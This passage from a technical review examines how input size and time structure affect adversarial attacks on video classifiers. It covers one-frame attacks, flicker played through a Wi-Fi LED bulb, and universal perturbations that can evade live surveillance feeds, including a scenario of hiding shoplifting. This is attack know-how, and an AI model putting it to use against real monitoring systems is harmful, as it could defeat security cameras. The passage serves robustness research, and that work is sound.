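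More generally, suppose an attack on a single frame, at the full per-value budget, shifts the clip's score by *a*. Attacking all *T* frames shifts it by about *T* × *a*, as long as the model is close to linear. Averaging over frames makes *a* proportional to 1/*T*, so the total shift stays constant as *T* grows. Extra frames help the attacker only if the model's sensitivity to each frame falls more slowly than 1/*T*.

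| Sensitivity to each frame | Effect of more frames, fixed per-value budget | Effect of more frames, fixed total L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/T (averaged scores) | Shift stays the same | Shift falls as 1/√T |
| Falls as 1/√T (random starting weights) | Shift grows as √T | Shift stays the same |
| Does not fall (summed scores) | Shift grows as T | Shift grows as √T |

Summing the frames' scores, as in the last row, leaves the classifier as easy to fool as averaging them does, because a sum and an average always choose the same class. Summing multiplies the shift in the scores by T, but it also multiplies the clean scores by T, and the predicted label changes only when the shift exceeds the gap between the leading classes. For the same reason, no one can judge a model's robustness from its gradients without also knowing how large its scores are.

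Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved a related result for average pooling, a layer that replaces groups of neighbouring values with their mean. Pooling over *a* values divides the L2 norm of the gradient by √*a*. If a network used only average pooling to shrink its input to one value per channel, its gradients before training would not depend on input size. In tests on CIFAR-10, networks with average pooling were more robust than networks that shrank their input by skipping positions or keeping only the largest value in each group. But the benefit was smaller than predicted, because training increased the gradients of the average-pooling networks about tenfold. Averaging over time should help video models in the same way, though training may also undo some of that benefit.

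### What high-dimensional geometry implies

Another line of theory attributes adversarial examples to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, whatever the classifier. In these spaces, almost every point lies close to any region that is not tiny. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, a random point is typically about 1/√n from the equator. With 150,528 dimensions, more than 99% of the surface lies within 0.008 of the equator. If a classifier were wrong on the whole southern hemisphere, nearly every northern point would be within 0.008 of a misclassified point.

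Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a bound for much rarer errors. They considered points on two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and a classifier that must tell which sphere a point is on. If it errs on a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most about

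Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into standard deviations on the bell curve. With a 1% error rate, the limit is 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.006 in 150,528. No arrangement of the errors can beat it. The best a classifier can do is gather all its errors into one round cap, and in high dimensions even a 1% cap reaches almost to the equator.

Gilmer and colleagues then trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no mistakes on 20 million new points, yet an attack that moved points only along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors. Given unlimited data, a simpler network whose design suited the task learned the boundary perfectly and had no adversarial examples. On this task, then,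 even a small error rate is dangerous in high dimensions, but errors can be avoided.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument from spheres to any data distribution with strong enough concentration of measure, again for classifiers that make some errors. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dropped the requirement that the classifier make errors. They treated images as points in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1, with one dimension per value. For any class that the classifier assigns to at most half of the cube, the probability that a random image is misclassified or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε is at least

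1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

U is the peak density of the class, which equals 1 if its images are spread evenly over the cube and rises as they crowd together. The formula includes a correction from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026). With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.3%. The formula does not depend on the number of dimensions, so the same L2 distance of 1 is enough for a frame or a clip. When that distance is spread over the clip's larger number of values, each value changes less.

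The formula gives no useful guarantee for the L∞ budgets that most attack papers use. It has the same form for L∞ as for L2, and its result is negative at ε = 8/255 even with U = 1. Shafahi and colleagues showed that some regions of the cube do expand that slowly under L∞ changes, so this is not a flaw in the proof.

A more serious objection is that photographs are not spread evenly over the cube. Almost every point in it is an image of static. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) showed that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have nearly all its images in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. It also showed that a robust classifier exists if each class occupies its own region and the regions are far enough apart. That classifier assigns each region, plus a margin around it, to the right class.

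Pal and colleagues gave an example with two classes on a sphere. The first class lies within 0.1 of one point, with a density that rises without limit towards that point, and the second is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat cut between the classes is a robust classifier, but the corresponding bound from Shafahi and colleagues drops below zero because the peak density is infinite. The two results are consistent because the earlier theorem applies only when the density is not too high. Pal and colleagues also cite human vision as evidence that robust classification of natural images is possible, but their theorem does not give a general way to construct a robust classifier.

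Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how tightly images are packed within real classes. For each class, they took at least 30,000 images, fitted the smallest box around them that was aligned with their main directions of variation, and expressed its volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of values in an image. A larger λ means tighter packing. For photographs of 30 kinds of food, the average λ rose from 0.82 at 32 pixels a side to 2.27 at 96. At that λ, the formula above guarantees adversarial examples only if the mean squared change exceeds about 2.27/π = 0.72, which means moving a typical value by 85% of the distance from black to white. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows a mean squared change of at most 0.001.

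These measurements probably overstate how tightly the images are packed. At 96 pixels, there are 27,648 dimensions, almost as many as there are images, and most of those images were altered copies of a few hundred originals. A box around so few independent examples will be too thin in many directions. But the gap between 0.001 and 0.72 is so wide that correcting a moderate error would not restore the guarantee. Tight packing also does not prove that robust classifiers exist, because the classes must be far apart too, and nobody has a practical way to check that for natural images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, similarly concludes that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

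### Experiments with image resolution

Because the theorems do not settle the question for real images, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also ran experiments. They shrank large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, which kept the subject the same while varying the number of input values about 39-fold, from 12,288 to 480,000. The three datasets contained images of vegetable seeds, images of 30 kinds of food (Food-30), and AI-generated images that the classifier must attribute to one of ten image generators (ResynthDB). For each dataset and resolution, they trained four kinds of network under four conditions, making 192 networks in total. The conditions were no defence, JPEG compression, denoising and adversarial training.

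For each network, they searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled it on each image, and reported the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per value, at which 90% of attacks succeeded. For the most robust network at each size, the required MSE fell about 6-fold on Food-30 between 64 and 400 pixels, about 15-fold on the seeds and more than 20-fold on ResynthDB.

The total L2 norm, however, equals √(MSE × 3 × side²), so it falls only if the MSE drops more than 39-fold.

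| Dataset and network | Fall in MSE, 64 to 400 pixels | L2 norm at 64 pixels | L2 norm at 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30, ResNet50, adversarially trained | 5.6-fold | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Food-30, ResNet50, undefended | 7.8-fold | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| ResynthDB, EfficientNet, undefended | 8.4-fold | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| ResynthDB, ResNet50, undefended | 132-fold | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| ResynthDB, ResNet50, adversarially trained | 235-fold | 0.80 | 0.32 |

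On Food-30, attackers needed a perturbation with a higher total L2 norm to fool the classifier on larger images, for all 16 combinations of network and defence, but they could spread it over so many more pixels that each pixel changed less. On ResynthDB, seven of the 16 combinations needed a lower total norm at 400 pixels, so those networks became easier to fool as measured by both total and per-pixel change.

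The square-root rule also predicts a 39-fold fall, because under it the L2 norm needed for a given rise in loss does not depend on input size. The networks on Food-30 lost robustness more slowly than the rule predicts, and some on ResynthDB lost it much faster. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect is stronger when a task relies on weak cues. Identifying an image generator probably depends on faint traces that shrinking the image destroys, so the high-resolution networks may have learned finer and more fragile patterns. The experiment cannot separate the effect of these patterns from the effect of having more input values, because image detail and the number of values increased together.

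The size of the network's input cannot be the whole cause. Networks built on CLIP, a pretrained image model, first resize every image to 224 × 224, so they always process 150,528 values. Yet the MSE needed to fool the undefended version on Food-30 fell 6.5-fold. The number of values the attacker controlled before resizing did change, as did the amount of detail in the original image.

Some of these perturbations are also too small for practical use. For the undefended ResNet50 on ResynthDB at 400 pixels, the typical change was about 0.06 of one step on the 0–255 scale. Saving the image in an ordinary 8-bit format would round most of that away.

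In the same study, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that, in the cube with bounded density, the extra perturbation needed for a targeted attack, relative to the size of an untargeted one, vanishes as the input grows. In the experiments, a targeted attack at 64 pixels needed between 3.5 and 3.8 times the MSE of an untargeted one, on average. At 400 pixels, the ratio fell to 2.3 for seeds and 2.6 for food, but was 3.9 for ResynthDB.

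In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) resized the images in three small-image datasets. They found that robustness generally fell as images grew, but was also poor for very small images under all but one attack. Accuracy on clean images fell at those sizes too, and they suspect overfitting.

### Attacks on part of the input

So far, the attacker could change every input value. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) kept the input size fixed and varied the share of values the attacker controlled. They picked a random subset of the 150,528 values in each of 10,000 ImageNet images, ran PGD on that subset alone and recorded how often a ResNet50 was wrong. The error rate dropped sharply only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the values.

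A larger budget could make up for controlling a smaller share of the values, and vice versa. If r is the share the attacker controls, success under an L∞ budget of ε depends almost entirely on ε × r. Controlling a tenth of the values with a budget of 8 is about as effective as controlling all of them with a budget of 0.8. Even that smaller budget would fool many ordinary classifiers, so the attacker can lose control of many values before success drops. Under an L2 budget, success depends on ε × √r, so losing control of values reduces success less. Smaller networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST followed the same pattern.

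Godfrey and colleagues derived both formulas from a linear classifier. Under L∞, a random tenth of the weights contributes, on average, a tenth of the total effect. Under L2, the attacker makes up for some of the lost effect by making larger changes to the values they can still alter. The close match with deep networks supports the near-linear account of adversarial examples, at least for this kind of attack.

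Under the L∞ formula, an attacker who controlled one frame in 32 with a budget of 8 would do about as well as one who controlled the whole clip with a budget of 0.25. The formula may not hold for video frames, because Godfrey and colleagues chose their values at random. The values in a frame are neighbours, the attacker may choose the frame that matters most, and the model may weight some frames more than others. Godfrey and colleagues note that attackers who choose a subspace carefully can do better than their random baseline.

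### From pixels to frames

These image experiments all varied either the resolution of a single picture or the share of it that the attacker could change, but not the number of frames. A higher resolution adds finer detail to one picture, while a longer clip adds more frames, most of them nearly the same as the ones next to them.

Shafahi and colleagues enlarged images of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They proved that the L2 perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier then grows by exactly a factor of b. The L2 norm of the image grows by the same factor, so the larger digits are no more vulnerable in principle. The same reasoning applies to a frozen video that repeats one photograph T times. A defender can average the frames and classify the result. Any perturbation of the video with an L2 norm of √T × ε changes the averaged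 frame by at most ε, so the video classifier is exactly as robust as the photograph classifier under the same per-value budget.

Ordinary training did not produce this solution for the enlarged digits. Classifiers trained without a defence became much easier to fool as the blocks grew. With adversarial training, the results came close to the theory, and doubling the width of the image doubled the L2 perturbation that the classifier could withstand. A video network trained in the ordinary way might similarly fail to use the repetition between frames.

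Real videos also contain movement, so their frames are not exact copies. Shafahi and colleagues attribute differences in robustness mainly to how varied the images are, not to how many values they have. They compared digits enlarged to 3,136 values with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072, and found the photographs far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. If they are right, 32 frames of a person sitting still would add little vulnerability, and a crowded street might add more. Researchers could test this directly by training one architecture on the same videos with 4, 8, 16 and 32 frames and reporting the smallest successful perturbation both per value and as a total L2 norm.

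## How much of a video must an attacker change?

An attacker can often fool a video classifier by altering a single frame. Researchers call an attack sparse if it leaves most frames, or most pixels, unchanged. A change to one frame is hard to see because it is on screen for only about a thirtieth of a second, and it takes less computation than changing every frame.

Against a model that averages its frames' scores, altering one frame in 32 moves the clip's score only 1/32 as far as making the same kind of change to every frame. For one frame to be enough, either the attacker has to make a larger change or the model has to give that frame more than its share of influence. (Budgets in this section are steps on the 0–255 scale.)

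### Errors that a recurrent network carries forward

Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, attacked recurrent classifiers that take in 40 frames. The attack looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

λ · (‖δ₁‖ + ‖δ₂‖ + … + ‖δ_T‖) − L

Here ‖δ₁‖ is the L2 norm of the change to the first frame, L is the loss for the true class, and λ is the weight given to the size of the perturbation. The sum in brackets is the L2,1 norm, which, for the same overall L2 norm, is smaller when the changes are concentrated in fewer frames. A change of length 16 in one frame has an L2,1 norm of 16. Four changes of length 8 in four frames have the same overall L2 norm, √(4 × 8²) = 16, but an L2,1 norm of 32. The attack therefore changes a frame only if doing so raises the loss enough to offset the added penalty. With an ordinary L2 penalty, a slight change to one more frame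 adds almost nothing to the penalty, so the attack tends to alter every frame a little.

On UCF101 videos, the perturbation was largest in the early frames and faded to almost nothing by the end, yet the network also mislabelled the later, nearly clean frames. This happened because the network's internal state carries information from each frame to the next. If a network keeps 95% of its state at each step, a change to the first frame still has 14% of its original effect 39 frames later. If it keeps only 80%, about 0.02% remains. An early change can also affect every later step, whereas a change to the last frame affects only one.

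Wei and colleagues then allowed changes only to the first few frames:

| Frames altered, out of 40 | Attack success rate | Mean absolute perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

The attacks in these rows did not have the same limit on perturbation size. The perturbation score rose about 28-fold as the number of altered frames fell, so the attack compensated for altering fewer frames by making larger changes. The error carried into later frames also fades. In one of four example videos with eight altered frames, the network labelled the last four frames correctly.

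If memory spreads the error, a model without memory should resist the attack better. Wei and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with simple averaging and altered 20 of the 40 frames. The attack succeeded on 87.3% of videos, compared with 95.2% for a basic recurrent network and 100% for LSTM and GRU, which retain information for longer. This order fits the explanation, but the gap is modest, perhaps because the attacker still altered half the frames.

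### Weak frame positions in convolutional networks

A 3D convolutional network carries no state from one frame to the next, but it can still depend heavily on particular frames. In *Just One Moment*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020) used 4,000 videos, ten from each class in the Kinetics-400 test set, to attack I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN, a deeper 3D network. Each network takes 32 frames as input. The researchers altered one frame position at a time, in 30 small steps along the sign of the gradient.

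In I3D, the attack worked far better on frames 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31 than on the rest. Two features of its first layers explain this:

1. The first layer slides a filter across five frames at a time and moves it forward two frames at each step. The next layer keeps only every second result. The surviving windows are centred on frames 1, 5, 9 and so on.
2. The filter's weights are uneven. Their average sizes across the five frames are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, so the last frame in each window counts most. In the window centred on frame 5, that is frame 7.

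The weights over the remaining windows add up to 0.11 for frame 7, and to 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 for frames 8, 9 and 10. The pattern then repeats. I3D skips windows by design, but its weights come from training, so another trained copy might have its weak frames elsewhere.

SlowFast's weak frames are the eight that enter both of its branches. The fast branch takes all 32 frames, and the slow branch takes every fourth frame (1, 5, 9 and so on up to 29).

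The early layers of ir-CSN skip no frames, and the model has no such pattern. Yet with a budget of 16, attacks on even the least effective frame position succeeded 75.4% of the time. Uneven treatment of frames therefore explains which frame is weakest in I3D and SlowFast, but not why attacking one frame is enough.

Part of the answer may be that a single frame already contains most of what these models use. *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (Hwang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested four models, the same three plus a network called X3D, on videos frozen by repeating one frame throughout. Of the videos that all four had classified correctly when moving, the models still classified 62% to 69% correctly when frozen. A perturbed frame could likewise contain strong evidence for a wrong class. But a clip with one altered frame also has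 31 clean ones, most of which would support the right label if shown alone, so a model that averaged the evidence across frames would usually still choose that label. The failure of these models suggests that ordinary training does not teach them to use the repetition between frames as a safeguard.

Hwang and colleagues found the weakest frame position in each network and attacked only that frame, which was the 31st in I3D, the 29th in SlowFast and the first in ir-CSN.

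| Attack | I3D | SlowFast | ir-CSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame, ε = 2 | 83% | 73% | 60% |
| One frame, ε = 4 | 95% | 90% | 79% |
| One frame, ε = 8 | 99% | 96% | 91% |
| One frame, ε = 16 | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| Attack by Wei and colleagues | 81% | 72% | 68% |

The figures are attack success rates. The older attack did worse in all but one comparison, and Hwang and colleagues attribute its weaker results to its reliance on recurrent memory.

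An attacker can find the weakest frame without gradients. Random noise of up to 64 in a single frame fools the model on few videos, but it succeeds most often when it is in the weakest position. 100 random clips were enough to identify that position.

### Do viewers notice?

In the same study, fifteen people compared original videos with altered versions. The 48 altered videos were made from four originals, using four budgets and three target models. Participants watched each version for three seconds, with a grey image in between, and reported whether the two differed. They also compared altered frames with the originals as still images, viewing each for two seconds.

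Participants easily spotted the larger changes in the stills but hardly ever in the videos. The conference version of *Just One Moment* (2021) shows two sample frames altered with a budget of 8. 87% of participants noticed the change in each still, but only 7% and 13% noticed it in the corresponding videos. Across the test, participants reported differences in the altered videos less often than in pairs of identical originals. They easily detected a rival attack that makes the whole video flicker.

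The test was small, with four source videos and 15 viewers, and it covered only normal playback. A moderator who paused on the altered frame might well notice the change. By the usual definition, such a clip is an adversarial example as a video, but its altered frame might not be one by itself.

### One pattern for many videos

Hwang and colleagues also computed single-frame universal perturbations, which work on videos the attacker has never seen. They averaged the gradients over up to 1,500 videos and tested the result on 1,000 others. With a budget of 32, the success rate was above 80% for all three models. For I3D and SlowFast, it rose above 90% when they computed the perturbation from all eight weak positions, using 500 or 1,000 videos, and inserted it at the weakest one.

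An attacker targeting a live camera may not know at which frame the software will start its clip, and a perturbation made for one position in the clip can be less effective at another. In the *Temporal Shuffling* experiments, attacking every frame reduced accuracy to between 0.3% and 8.3%. Repeating a single altered frame throughout the clip put its perturbation at the wrong positions and removed most of the attack's effect, with accuracy recovering to between 46% and 61%.

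In I3D and SlowFast, weak frames recur every four frames, so an attacker can reach them without knowing where the clip starts. The attacker inserts the universal pattern into the first four frames of every 32, and one of those four is always a weak frame. With a pattern computed from 1,000 videos, this fooled both models more than 70% of the time. But the universal attacks used budgets of 32 to 64, and the viewer test only went up to 16, so it does not show whether people would notice these changes.

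### Transformers and newer sparse attacks

No one seems to have published a test that attacks current video transformers one frame position at a time. None of the 14 attacks listed in VCR-Bench, the benchmark from Plinskiy and colleagues, is a one-frame attack. A transformer that merges neighbouring frames into one patch could weight those frames as unevenly as I3D's first layer does, and the same experiment would show whether it does.

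Less specific tests suggest that transformers are also vulnerable. *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (2025) reports that a sparse attack cut the accuracy of a Video Swin transformer, trained on UCF101 without a defence, from 59.9% to 5.4%. Two versions of an attack that selects frames by their influence on the output reduced the transformer's accuracy to 19.3% and 20.7%, about a third of its clean accuracy. A 3D ResNet-18 kept about a quarter of its clean accuracy under the same two versions, so the transformer did only slightly better.

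*SVASTIN* (Pan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) attacked another transformer, MViT. The method learns a pattern typical of a chosen target class and blends it into the fine detail of the video. On Kinetics-400, it made MViT assign the target class a probability above 90% in all 400 attempts, and it changed the videos less, measured by mean squared error, than the three attacks it was compared with.

Pan and colleagues present SVASTIN as a sparse attack, but their published scores do not show that it alters few frames or pixels. They report an L2,1 score instead of the share of pixels altered. For all four attacks on MViT, including one not designed to be sparse, this score is about 0.083 times the mean squared error. A score that measured how concentrated the changes are would not track their overall size so closely. The results are still good evidence that faint targeted attacks work on a transformer.

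*Towards Decision-based Sparse Attacks on Video Recognition (2023)* directly limits the number of altered pixels. Its attack, V-DSA, changes a small set of pixels in each frame and uses optical flow, an estimate of how things move between frames, to link the altered pixels over time. The changes are sparse within each frame but run through the whole clip.

### What the attacker gains from choosing

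If video models were fragile mainly because attackers can change so many values, changing only one of 32 frames should be much less effective than changing all of them. The *Temporal Shuffling* experiments allow this comparison at equal budgets on 1,900 videos. The figures are the accuracy after the attack.

| Attack | I3D | SlowFast | ir-CSN | X3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frame, ε = 8 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 9.9% | 1.7% |
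| All frames, ε = 4 | 0.3% | 2.3% | 8.3% | 1.8% |
| All frames, ε = 8 | 0.2% | 2.3% | 8.1% | 1.7% |

At a budget of 8, perturbing the other frames as well adds almost nothing to the attack's success. For the 32-frame models, the one-frame perturbation at this budget has only about a third of the L2 norm of the all-frame perturbation at a budget of 4. But these attacks all succeed so often that the comparison cannot show how much the other frames would help at smaller budgets. In the earlier study, perturbing one frame at a budget of 2 left 17% to 40% of videos correctly classified, so perturbing more frames could have helped.

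The extra frames can still help an attacker by giving more choices of which to alter. *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues, 2021) combined added noise with slight shifts in pixel positions, and altered one frame out of 40. It compared always attacking the first frame with searching for the best frame to attack.

| Model, on UCF101 | First frame | Chosen frame |
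|---|---|---|
| I3D | 47.6% | 99.9% |
| Inception-v3, an image network | 68.9% | 70.4% |
| Image network with LSTM | 56.2% | 57.2% |

For I3D, choosing which frame to change doubled the success rate. The rate still rose from 48.1% to 88.6% with the L2,1 norm capped at 0.08, so the gain does not come from allowing larger changes. On 100 videos, the search gave the same success rates as trying every frame, and it took 16 seconds per video instead of 70. Attackers without the model's weights can also search for key frames, as in *Sparse Black-box Video Attack with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), but this requires additional queries to the model.

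Choosing the frame helped little against the recurrent model because its early frames were usually the best targets anyway, as one would expect if it carries errors forward. When the attacker could choose the frame, this model was the hardest of the three to fool, although Wei and colleagues had found recurrent models easier to fool than averaging ones. The two results are compatible, since a long memory helps an attacker who alters the early frames, while I3D has a few frames with far more influence than the rest.

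An attacker who can change one frame therefore benefits from a longer clip only if it adds a frame with more influence than any in the shorter clip. In I3D, frames 3 and 7 have nearly the same weight in the first layer, so a longer clip may mostly add frames with similar influence.

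## What can an attacker do with changes over time?

Each attack in the previous section added noise that could equally well appear in a photograph. Video also allows perturbations that consist of differences between frames. If a lamp slowly changes colour, each frame has only a slight tint, and a single photograph cannot show the change.

A perturbation that varies from frame to frame depends on timing. An attacker who edits a stored video can match each change to its intended frame, but one who interferes with a live camera feed does not know where the model's clips begin.

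### Flicker

*Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2020) describes an attack that shifts the color of every pixel in a frame by the same amount and varies the shift from frame to frame. The main target was a version of I3D that takes in 90 frames of 224 × 224 pixels. The attacker chooses three offsets per frame, one each for red, green and blue, for a total of 270 values. Changing every pixel separately would involve 13,547,520 values, about 50,000 times as many.

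The attack searches for the offsets δ that minimise

λ · (β₁D₁ + β₂D₂) + A

The term A measures how far the attack is from success, and is zero once a wrong class is more probable than the true one by a set margin. D₁ and D₂ are penalties that make the flicker harder to see, and λ, β₁ and β₂ set their weights. D₁, the thickness penalty, is the average squared offset. D₂, the roughness penalty, is the average squared change from one frame to the next plus the average squared change in that change. The second part of D₂ penalises a sudden spike but not a steady rise. For example, offsets of 0, 5 and 0 in three consecutive frames change by +5 and then −5, a difference of −10, while offsets of 0, 5 and 10 change by +5 both times, a difference of zero.

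Reducing thickness can increase roughness, and vice versa. For a video of a person juggling, Pony and colleagues computed one flicker with only the thickness penalty and another with only the roughness penalty. On the 0–255 scale used throughout this section, the thin flicker had an average offset of 7.6 and an average change between frames of 12.3, compared with 19.0 and 5.6 for the smooth flicker. Pony and colleagues judged the smooth flicker less noticeable, although its average offset was more than twice as large.

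A flicker computed separately for each video fooled I3D every time, with an average offset of only 2.6. This test excluded videos that the model already misclassified or had overfitted. A flicker designed to work on every video in one class had an average offset of 33 and fooled the model on 90.2% of videos, averaged over 100 classes. A universal flicker, computed from about 20,000 videos and tested on 5,000 others, fooled it on 93.0% with an average offset of 40. The universal attack also fooled three smaller 3D networks on 77% to 90% of videos. These networks take in 16 frames, so the attacker had only 48 values to choose.

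Offsets of 40 are large, and strong flicker of any kind confuses these models. Pony and colleagues therefore compared the universal flicker with random flicker at four limits on offset size. In one comparison, they shuffled the optimised flicker's values across frames and colour channels. In another, they randomly set each value to the optimised flicker's lowest or highest value. The figures are attack success rates on I3D.

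| Largest offset | Optimised flicker | Shuffled | Random extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 26.2% | 11.9% | 12.2% |
| 26 | 58.4% | 22.9% | 23.6% |
| 38 | 78.1% | 29.3% | 34.2% |
| 51 | 93.0% | 42.0% | 48.0% |

The optimised flicker was at least twice as successful as its shuffled version at every limit, so the arrangement of the values matters. But shuffling also mixes up the colours, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of order in time. A further comparison with a constant tint of the same strength would have shown how much of the damage comes from the colour change alone.

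### Flicker from a light bulb

A flicker has no spatial detail, so an attacker can produce it with a lamp instead of editing the video. The lamp's pattern must work whichever frame the model starts from. During optimisation, Pony and colleagues therefore shifted the flicker by a random number of frames each time they applied it to a video, and moved any values pushed off the end back to the start. The resulting universal flicker fooled I3D on 83.1% of videos when tested with random shifts. Its average offset was 46, compared with 40 for the version that needed exact timing.

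They then played flickers through a colour LED bulb, controlled over Wi-Fi, in a room where a person performed actions in front of a camera. This required several adjustments:

- A lamp cannot emit negative light, so they set its normal brightness to about half the maximum and varied it up and down from there.
- They calibrated the colours, because the camera did not respond equally to the bulb's red, green and blue light.
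- They used smoother patterns, because the bulb takes time to change brightness.

I3D classified the latest 90 frames twice a second. At 25 frames per second, those frames cover 3.6 seconds.

In one version of the test, Pony and colleagues computed a flicker from a recording of the scene, then used it in a similar scene with the person in a different position and different clothes. The model's label changed from "ironing" to "drawing" after a short delay, because many of the 90 frames were initially from before the attack. Another version used a universal flicker and needed no earlier recording, but people in the room could see the light changing.

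Pony and colleagues published example videos of the bulb attack but no overall success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how reliably. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, found no other physical attack on action recognition. It reports a 93% success rate for the bulb, but that figure comes from the digital test, in which the flicker did not have to work at unknown start times.

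### Unknown clip boundaries

An attacker who intercepts a live feed has the same timing problem as one with a lamp. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2018) studied this problem using C3D, which takes in 16 frames at a time. Suppose the attacker repeatedly adds a 16-frame perturbation to the feed. If the model's clip begins at the fifth frame of the perturbation, the clip gets perturbation frames 5 to 16, followed by frames 1 to 4 of the next copy.

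Knowing when the first clip starts does not always help, because many systems use overlapping clips. If a new clip starts every eight frames, every second clip contains the last half of one copy and the first half of the next.

A mistimed perturbation is less effective because the best change to a frame depends on the frame's position in the clip. The researchers computed perturbations for the same frame at different positions in a clip. The perturbations for the fifth and ninth positions had a correlation of only 0.39, where 1 would mean that they differed only in strength. Hwang and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they shuffled the frames of attacked videos, which removed almost all of the attack's effect on I3D and SlowFast.

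The 2018 paper's solution uses a repeating 16-frame perturbation, which can line up with a 16-frame clip in only 16 ways. Each is a circular shift, in which frames that drop off one end return at the other. A perturbation that works under all 16 shifts will therefore work wherever the clip starts. The attacker still has to know how the model samples frames. If the model took every fourth frame, for instance, a 16-frame clip would contain only four different frames of the perturbation, each repeated four times.

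Attackers also may not know when the event they want to hide will happen. A shoplifter's accomplice might have to alter the feed all day, and if the system then mislabelled everything, someone would soon investigate. So the researchers designed the perturbation to disrupt one target activity and leave the others correctly labelled. They trained a network to generate a perturbation p that minimises the following sum, added up over all 16 shifts:

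λ · Σ −log(1 − Q(x + p)) + Σ −log Q(x + p)

Q is the probability the model assigns to a clip's true class. The first sum covers clips of the target activity, and the second covers clips of all other activities. With λ = 1, a target clip adds 2.3 to the first sum if Q is 0.9, but only 0.11 if Q is 0.1. The second sum shrinks as Q rises, so the best perturbation keeps Q high for clips of other activities.

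The main test used UCF101, with applying lipstick as the target activity. The perturbation could change each value by up to 10, and it made the model misclassify more than 80% of the target clips.

In *Universal 3-Dimensional Perturbations for Black-Box Attacks on Video Recognition Systems*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021) also optimised over every shift in time, but with far fewer values to choose. They used two kinds of noise that computer-graphics software generates from a formula to create natural-looking textures. Gabor noise needed three parameters. Perlin noise needed five, which set how quickly the pattern varies across the frame and over time, how many layers of detail it has, and how its values become colours.

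Xie and colleagues chose the parameters using a C3D model and 500 videos from HMDB51. With a budget of 8, the noise then fooled C3D and I3D on 80% to 93% of videos from UCF101 and a collection of surveillance footage. About half of this success came from the texture itself, since the same kinds of noise with random parameters fooled the models on 40% to 53% of videos. Noise with the same budget but independent at every pixel fooled them on less than 10%.

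A universal flicker limited to offsets of 13 fooled I3D on only 26% of videos. The two studies used different models and datasets, but the gap suggests that attacks are much less effective without spatial detail.

### One pattern on every frame

An attacker can also avoid the timing problem by adding the same pattern to every frame. Shifting the pattern in time or skipping frames does not change it. It takes a sixteenth of the storage of a 16-frame perturbation, and the 2018 paper suggests that an attacker might put it on the camera lens as a transparent film.

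*Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* compares this fixed pattern with the circular perturbation, which can vary from frame to frame. If an attack on video needs to change over time, the fixed pattern should do clearly worse. The fixed pattern made C3D misclassify 87.58% of the lipstick clips, and the circular perturbation 87.52%. Another passage in the paper gives the circular perturbation's success as 84%, which would put the fixed pattern a few percentage points ahead. With either figure, varying the perturbation over time brought no benefit.

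This is evidence against the idea that video models are easy to fool because attackers can use the time axis. It applies most clearly to actions that a model can recognise from a single frame, and applying lipstick is probably one of them. The result was different on Jester, a dataset of hand gestures, where motion matters more. For the gesture "shaking hand", the fixed pattern succeeded on 70.92% of clips and the circular perturbation on 79.03%. Varying the perturbation over time seems to have helped there, but the fixed pattern still fooled the model on most clips.

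The table shows how many values an attacker would choose with each type of perturbation for a clip of 90 frames, each 224 × 224 pixels.

| Perturbation | Varies across the frame | Varies over time | Values to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel separately | Yes | Yes | 13,547,520 |
| Same pattern on every frame | Yes | No | 150,528 |
| Flicker | No | Yes | 270 |
| Perlin noise | Yes | Yes | 5 |
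| Gabor noise | Yes | Yes | 3 |

An attacker clearly does not need to choose millions of values independently to succeed. However, the number of values an attacker can choose independently is separate from the input dimension. These perturbations still alter frames throughout the clip, so their success does not show that a model would be equally vulnerable if it took in fewer pixels or frames.

### Added frames and changed styles

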